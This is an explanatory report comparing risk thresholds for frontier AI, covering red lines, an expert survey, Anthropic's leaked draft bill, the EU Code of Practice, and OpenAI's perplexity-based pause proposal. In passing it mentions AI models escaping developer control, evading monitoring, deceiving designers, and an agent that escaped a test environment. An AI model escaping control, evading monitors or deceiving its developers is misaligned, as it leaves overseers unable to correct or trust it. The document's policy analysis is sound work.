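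Banning a capability outright avoids choosing a numerical risk limit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "red lines" for model capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. It cites a list that Western and Chinese scientists agreed on in March 2024. The list would forbid any AI system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, unduly seeking power, substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceiving its designers about these abilities.

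One advantage of red lines for extinction-scale harm is that a company cannot trade them against profit or convenience. But a regulator still has to decide how sure a tester must be that a model has not crossed one, and red lines that use words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are as vague as the companies' own thresholds. A red line also gives no guidance on a model just short of it.

For extinction risk, the most workable rule may be a fixed maximum probability, with a ban on any system whose developer cannot show that it meets that limit. Setting the limit would still be a political choice. The ban would apply in most cases for now, because no developer can show that the probability is as low as 1 in a million.

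### Where benefits come in

Under HSE's framework, benefits can normally justify a risk only if it is below the ceiling, whereas Anthropic, under its policy, weighs benefits against risks without a ceiling.

The difference is greatest for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives a year, but carried a one in a million yearly chance of human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, so a comparison of expected deaths would favour release. A regulator with a ceiling of one in ten million a year would refuse, however many lives the research saved. Refusing means accepting the deaths that the research would have prevented, but anyone who rejects the refusal has to accept that a large enough benefit could justify any chance of extinction.

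Benefits and risks also fall on different people. A company's customers and shareholders gain most directly from a new model, while a pandemic started with its help would also kill people who had never used it. HSE's ceiling exists partly to protect people who bear a risk but gain little from it.

A company that counts risk at the margin should count benefits the same way. If a rival's chatbot would give an attacker the same help, it would probably also give a doctor or a programmer much the same help. Subtracting what rivals already provide from the risks but not from the benefits would make nearly every release look worthwhile. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its policy requires it to analyze the benefits of keeping its existing models available or advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. The policy does not explicitly require this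 analysis to leave out benefits that rivals would provide anyway.

### Who experts think should decide

Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on these questions in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from a network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

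| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders, including governments, companies, academics and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last option had the lowest rating of all 98 statements, and it resembles how companies set thresholds in their voluntary frameworks. The experts' main concern was self-interest. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44).

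The experts came close to endorsing HSE's three bands. They wanted a threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25), another for broadly acceptable risk (0.91) and, for risks between the two, a duty to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90). They also wanted separate limits for different kinds of harm (1.22). They were less sure how to justify the numerical limits. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) had moderate support. On average, the experts were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02), which is roughly how HSE arrived at its figures.

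The experts gave only modest support to deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.56). On a closely related statement, that capability thresholds should mark the point where risk becomes unacceptable, private-sector respondents averaged −0.08 and the others 0.70. The experts were neutral on whether a company should be strictly forbidden to release a model that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00), mainly because they considered risk estimates unreliable. They preferred that the company examine the model further (1.49).

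The sample was not representative, and fewer than 130 people answered the questions about who should decide. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive and note that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey also measured experts' views of the process, not how much risk the public would accept. The experts supported taking advice from the public (0.66) less than from academics (1.43) or AI companies (1.12), and some worried that ordinary people lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That concern is a good reason to have specialists estimate the risk, but a weaker reason to let them choose how much risk to accept, because technical training does not make a person's tolerance for risk more valid than anyone else's.

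### Fifty casualties and a billion dollars

A dispute over a draft law in October 2026 showed how the public may react to such figures. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The danger also had to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

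Some readers took the figures as limits on acceptable harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage were apparently not a problem. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics argued that the bill let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts".

In the bill, the figures only defined how severe a harm had to be before the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model. They did not permit a company to kill 49 people, and they set no tolerable frequency for larger disasters. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a similar defence from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the figures came from California law, left companies liable for harm and did not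 restrict the government's other tools. He added that it was probably time to reconsider them.

The critics nonetheless had a point about the effect of the figures. California uses its definition of catastrophe mainly to decide which risks developers must assess and report, whereas in the draft the same numbers would have limited the government's power to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Victims of a danger below the figures might have had to rely largely on lawsuits after the harm.

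A limit based only on severity can also leave out some serious risks. The definition of catastrophic risk quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) counts only harm from "a single incident". A model almost certain to kill 40 people next week would not qualify, nor would one that enabled 2,000 separate cyberattacks costing $1 million each.

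The requirement of imminent danger is even harder to reconcile with a risk target. Suppose a model carried a steady 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of helping to start a pandemic. That risk would be 100 times a limit of 1 in 100,000, but on most days a court would have no reason to think a pandemic was about to begin. The rival FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress from different parties introduced in July, has the same weakness, because its trigger for emergency orders is a "present or impending catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

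The two bills differ more on who decides. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model on the department's own written finding. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized the draft for not telling the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

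Cimino defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He compared the procedure to urgent action on workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that officials can weigh harms against benefits for those ordinary dangers, but that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. Which error is worse depends on the harm at stake. A needless block costs money and delays useful work, but a court can lift it.

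Anthropic promised to rewrite the provisions that override state laws. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The regulator HSE published its limits for comment, but most people learned of Anthropic's proposed figures through a leak.

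## Whether AI developers and regulators could agree on one scale

The European Union has the closest thing to a shared rulebook for AI tiers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the duties that the EU's AI Act places on the most capable models. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter.

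These duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold is the same for every developer, but it only determines who has to follow the rules, not how much risk may remain once they do.

### What the EU Code requires

A developer that signs the Code must set measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the current model has not yet reached. The tiers "may additionally incorporate model propensities, risk estimates, and/or other suitable metrics", so a developer may derive them from risk estimates but does not have to.

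Developers must use capability tiers for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For other dangers, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The Code requires risk estimates in the assessment, although they are optional in the tiers. Signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" from each systemic risk, but the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". One of the Code's examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and another combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros but gives no figures. Even a numerical estimate can be vague. If a developer put a risk at 1% to 5% a year and the damage at €1 billion to €10 billion, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from €10 million to €500 million.

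Signatories to the Code must explain and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They may proceed with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". They must also include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and people who get around the safeguards.

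The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. With a risk target, a developer could calculate it. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year and past estimates had been up to ten times too low, the developer would accept only models with an estimated risk below 1 in 100,000 a year.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must fix it beforehand, so they cannot adjust it to suit a particular release. This constrains them only loosely, because they can revise their frameworks. They must record how and why they made any revision, and give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. A company that relaxed its criteria shortly before a release would therefore leave evidence.

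Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. The chapter's chairs call the Code "a voluntary tool" in their statement, so a company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Even following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

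The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

An official who thinks a company has accepted too much risk has no legal limit to compare that risk with. The official would have to show that the company's justification was inadequate, or that the company had not followed its own criteria.

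### Standards committees and the Paris discussions

Standards bodies have also concentrated on how to manage risk and left others to decide how much is acceptable. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard from the joint ISO and IEC committee SC 42, each organisation sets its own risk criteria. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, works on standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires the remaining risk of those systems to be "judged to be acceptable" but gives no figure. For general-purpose models, developers can rely on the Code until a European standard exists.

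The draft third edition of IEC 61508 comes closer than any other draft to a numerical target for AI. It keeps the failure rates for each safety integrity level (SIL) but does not cover Class III software, which probably includes large language models. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to apply any common scale, still prefers capability thresholds as a compromise.

Companies may write similar safety documents before they set similar limits. METR (2025) published a free template for a safety framework, based mainly on the Code, with sections on accepting risk and on estimated timelines to higher tiers. Frameworks that follow the template would be easier to compare, but each developer would still choose its own tiers.

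The Code also requires developers to name the kinds of attacker their security should withstand and to explain how far their measures align with relevant guidance, such as RAND's report on protecting model weights. That report defines five security levels, which could therefore become a common scale for security before one exists for misuse.

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) met in Paris with AI developers, the EU AI Office and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD's account, several participants said it was hard to translate between a limit on risk and a limit on capability. Organisations had set thresholds in different ways because they were unsure how to model the risk.

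Some participants doubted that aviation's one-in-a-billion limit could work for AI, because frontier systems keep changing, have many uses and have produced few incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. But nuclear engineers had years of operating experience in which to correct their estimates.

Participants also warned against applying the same standard of evidence to every danger. Cybercrime, for example, is well established, while the risks from autonomous AI are newer. A common scale might therefore have to start with cyberattacks and leave other dangers to separate rules.

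### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of common scale. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen before, with a lower score meaning better predictions. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

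log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually came next, and so on for n tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists the scores that OpenAI published, which it measured on its own internal computer code:

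| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

Pachocki expects more field-changing abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which ones. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stop at each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. One milestone might be a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The developers would then set the next limit.

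In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

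### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

Loss measures only what a model gains from pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and not what it gains later from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and behaving well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

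Kaplan also argues that developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He thinks this carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour, and if he is right, the limit could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

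Pachocki would track three things alongside perplexity: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would fill many of the gaps, but they would also bring back the capability-testing problems that perplexity was meant to avoid. He prefers perplexity because models soon master tests of specific tasks, whereas perplexity has remained usable for years.

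Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need a common set of texts that no model had seen in training.

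Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. If the minimum were 0.66, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would close 60% of the remaining gap. If it were 0.40, the same reduction would close only 17%. Equal distances between limits on the scale might therefore represent very different advances.

Even so, perplexity could be useful for coordination. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls it a natural measure to track and set limits on. Another METR researcher, speaking personally, considers it a better measure than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. If several developers agreed to stop at the same score, a careful one would have less reason to fear falling behind. OpenAI says it bore "a real competitive cost" when it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment.

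A shared perplexity limit could determine when developers stop, but not how much risk they may accept when they continue. A road speed limit also limits harm only indirectly, but traffic authorities have crash records that relate speed to deaths. Developers have no such records for perplexity, and Pachocki cannot predict what abilities the next improvement will bring.

The proposal could become closer to functional safety if developers attached a reliability target, based on tolerable risk, to each perplexity limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models at one limit would attempt ten dangerous actions a year, and society tolerated one undetected attempt in 100 years. Monitoring could then miss at most 1 attempt in 1,000 (0.01 ÷ 10). If models at the next limit would attempt 100 such actions a year, developers would have to prove, before building them, that monitoring would miss at most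 1 in 10,000.

### The conditions behind IEC 61508

The drafters of IEC 61508 had little pooled failure data, but the standard spread with help from a shared technology, suppliers that sold to many industries, independent certifiers and some support from regulators. AI has some of these advantages, but often in a different form.

The evidence is strongest for shared technology. Leading developers all train large models to predict text and then improve them with reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic published the same kind of measurement within two weeks of each other. The Paris participants noted that developers' frameworks cover similar dangers, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. But the technology changes much faster than the relays and controllers covered by IEC 61508, so if a committee took a decade to agree on a scale, the systems it was designed for might be obsolete.

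AI developers sell in even more markets than the makers of industrial controls do. The same model may serve hospitals, banks and software companies in dozens of countries, which gives its developer a reason to want one set of rules. OpenAI wrote its second framework to satisfy both California and the EU, which shows that companies already feel this pressure.

AI developers have less commercial incentive than sensor makers to adopt a common reliability scale. A sensor maker profits from a SIL rating because buyers need to know whether the sensor will work in their safety systems. AI developers often build safeguards for their own models, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, so they have less need to describe them in a standard way. That could change if companies began to buy classifiers or monitoring systems from specialist suppliers.

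Independent assessors do not yet certify AI safeguards the way TÜV certified safety controllers. METR and the UK AI Security Institute test models, and the Code requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to some versions of their models after release. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections are useful, but developers write the criteria for selecting evaluators, and evaluators have no common reliability scale against which to certify a safeguard.

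American companies have promised more auditing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits would be both internal and external. But an external audit may only check that a company follows its own procedures, so two companies could both pass while accepting very different risks.

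Legal recognition is strongest in Europe, where companies can use the Code to show that they comply with a binding law. This gives the Code more legal support than IEC 61508, which is not harmonised under any EU directive. The United States is further behind. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as telling companies to police themselves. Altman argues that discussing perplexity could advance the accord's aim of establishing common standards and best practices, but compliance would still be voluntary.

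The evidence is weakest for pooled failure data. The Code requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities and to take account of incidents and near misses involving similar models. The AI Office could combine these reports, but confidentiality rules may prevent other developers from seeing them. The reports might also omit the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a failure probability. Ten dangerous answers would imply a probability of 1 in 10 if they came from 100 serious requests, but 1 in 10,000 if they came from 100,000.

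Developers and regulators could agree on a scale despite missing data. AI standards bodies could prescribe development methods for classifiers and monitoring, as IEC 61508 does for software, but the link between a tier assigned this way and an actual failure rate would be even less certain than it is for software.

### A common scale and a common limit

Developers could agree on how to measure a safeguard's reliability without agreeing on how much risk to accept. They might define one class as safeguards that stop 99% of trained testers, each given the same equipment and 40 hours. Safeguards in a higher class might have to stop 99.9%. Companies and regulators could then compare safeguards even if they disagreed about which class a model needed. Developers would have to update the tests as attackers learned new methods, but technical experts could do much of that work.

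A common limit needs a political decision about who may impose how much risk on whom. It would also mean little without common methods. Suppose every developer promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 100,000, but one company's method gave estimates a hundred times lower than another's. The two companies could then allow very different risks under the same promise. A shared scale is therefore the more practical place to start, as it was for IEC 61508.

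Different national limits would cause more trouble for AI than for industrial plants. A poorly protected chemical plant mainly endangers people nearby, but a pandemic started with a chatbot's help could spread anywhere. If one country required safeguards that stopped 99.9% of attackers and another required only 90%, attackers would look for access in the second country, and people in both would bear the risk.
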